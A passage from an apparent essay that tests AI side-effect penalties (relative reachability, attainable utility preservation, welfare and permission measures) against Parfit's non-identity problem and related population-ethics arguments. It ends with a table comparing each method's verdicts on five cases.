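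The cheap plan may not harm those people, though it seems natural to say that it does, because the choice of plan affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm and is a different person. After three centuries, perhaps nobody alive under the cheap plan would have existed under the other one. Parfit asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

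The people who lack water can't say that the cheap plan made them worse off, because without it they would never have lived. Parfit calls this the *non-identity problem*. If an act is wrong only when it makes somebody worse off, then draining the aquifer isn't wrong, at least on account of these people, but most people think it is.

Whether a welfare measure counts the hardship depends on how the designer compares people. Suppose a typical life in three centuries is worth 40 points under the cheap plan and 70 under the other. If the measure follows particular people, nobody's score falls from 70 to 40, because different people would exist under each plan. Nor can we say that those who never exist have lost 70 points. Nebel describes the principle, which many philosophers accept, that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. One reason is that if the person never existed,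 there would be nobody for whom that was worse.

The measure could instead follow a role, such as "whoever farms this valley in 300 years". The value for that role does fall from 70 to 40. The formula that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use allows this, since its value functions needn't belong to particular people, or even to a known number of people. A designer could therefore count the hardship without changing the formula.

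This resembles Parfit's suggestion for cases in which the same number of people will live either way. He proposed that an outcome is worse if the people in it are worse off than the people who would have lived instead, even if it is worse for nobody. When the numbers differ and we add up everyone's welfare, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can come out better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion* and looked for a theory that would avoid it without creating other problems, but didn't find one.

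Other philosophers try to show that the people who lack water do have a complaint. Elizabeth Harman argued in 2004 that an act can harm people by causing them pain or illness, even if they would not have existed without it. But having a child always leads to some pain, so anyone who holds this view needs to explain why most parents do nothing wrong. James Woodward argued in 1986 that we can violate people's rights without making them worse off. In his example, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because he is black, and the plane then crashes. The refusal wronged him even though it saved his life.

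A permission standard could use Woodward's idea and say that future people have a right to water that nobody else may waive for them. Parfit replied to such arguments that people who knew the facts might be glad to be alive and waive the right themselves. Even if they would, nobody can ask them when the decision is made. If a designer counts only people who exist now, everyone entitled to object has agreed to cheap food.

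David Boonin argued in 2014 that we should accept the conclusion that such choices aren't wrong. On his view, a penalty for draining the aquifer would be a mistake unless the draining also harmed animals or people who would exist either way.

Relative reachability penalises the cheap plan without any of these arguments, because the plan makes states with a full aquifer unreachable. Its formula leaves out the people affected, which is why it gave a bad verdict on the kiosk and gives a good one here. AUP's verdict depends on whether the system's auxiliary goals need water.

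I find it hardest to accept the verdict of a welfare measure that compares each person's life only with the life that same person would otherwise have had. It would allow almost any burden on the distant future if people's lives were still worth living. Comparing roles solves this if the same number of people will live under each plan. If one plan leads to twice as many people, the designer also has to decide whether the additional lives count as a benefit.

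### The verdicts side by side

In the table, verdicts marked "formula" follow from the formula or rule once we have described the case, and verdicts marked "choice" depend on something the designer still has to decide.

| Case | Lost reachability | Agent's attainable utility | Welfare of those affected | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome demolition | Penalty (formula) | Penalty if an auxiliary goal involves the site (choice) | No penalty (formula) | Penalty, as nobody agreed beforehand (formula) |
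| Forest restored exactly | Lasting loss only if states include the past (choice) | Lasting loss only if states include the past (choice) | Penalty if animals count, or if people's wishes about origins do (choice) | Depends on who may decide (choice) |
| Changed password | Almost no penalty (formula) | Almost no penalty (formula) | Penalty if the model includes what people know (choice) | Penalty, as nobody asked for the change (formula) |
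| Altered preferences | Penalty if preferences are part of the state and hard to change back (choice) | Penalty if residents would have blocked an auxiliary goal (choice) | Penalty by earlier preferences, none by later ones (choice) | Depends on whether the vote counts (choice) |
| Different future people | Penalty (formula) | Penalty if an auxiliary goal needs water (choice) | Penalty if the measure compares roles, none if it compares particular people (choice) | Depends on whether future people have rights now (choice) |

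Thirteen of the twenty verdicts depend on a choice, including four of the five in the welfare column. A welfare measure can give an acceptable verdict in most of these cases, but only if the designer has already chosen correctly in each one.

Some of the disagreements are about whose interests count. AUP and a welfare measure disagree about the password because AUP concerns the assistant's options and the welfare measure concerns the family's. The squirrels in the wood and the bats in the kiosk matter only if animals' interests count. Part of the dispute about the aquifer is whether people who don't exist yet can have rights.

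Other disagreements are about how to measure interests that everyone agrees should count. In the town case, the residents' earlier and later preferences give opposite results. For the walker in the copied wood, the question is whether welfare consists of having good experiences or of getting what one wants. In the kiosk case, relative reachability uses lost states as a rough substitute for lost interests, and the substitute is wrong.

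The remaining disagreements would continue even if everyone agreed on whose interests count and how to measure them. Suppose the wood had no animals in it and nobody cared whether it was the original. Elliot and Cohen would still say replacing it with a copy was a loss, just as Routley says the last man does wrong. Under Parfit's suggestion about the aquifer, an outcome can also be worse without being worse for anybody, but how good it is still depends on how well people's lives go. Elliot and Cohen think something can be lost even if every life goes just as well.
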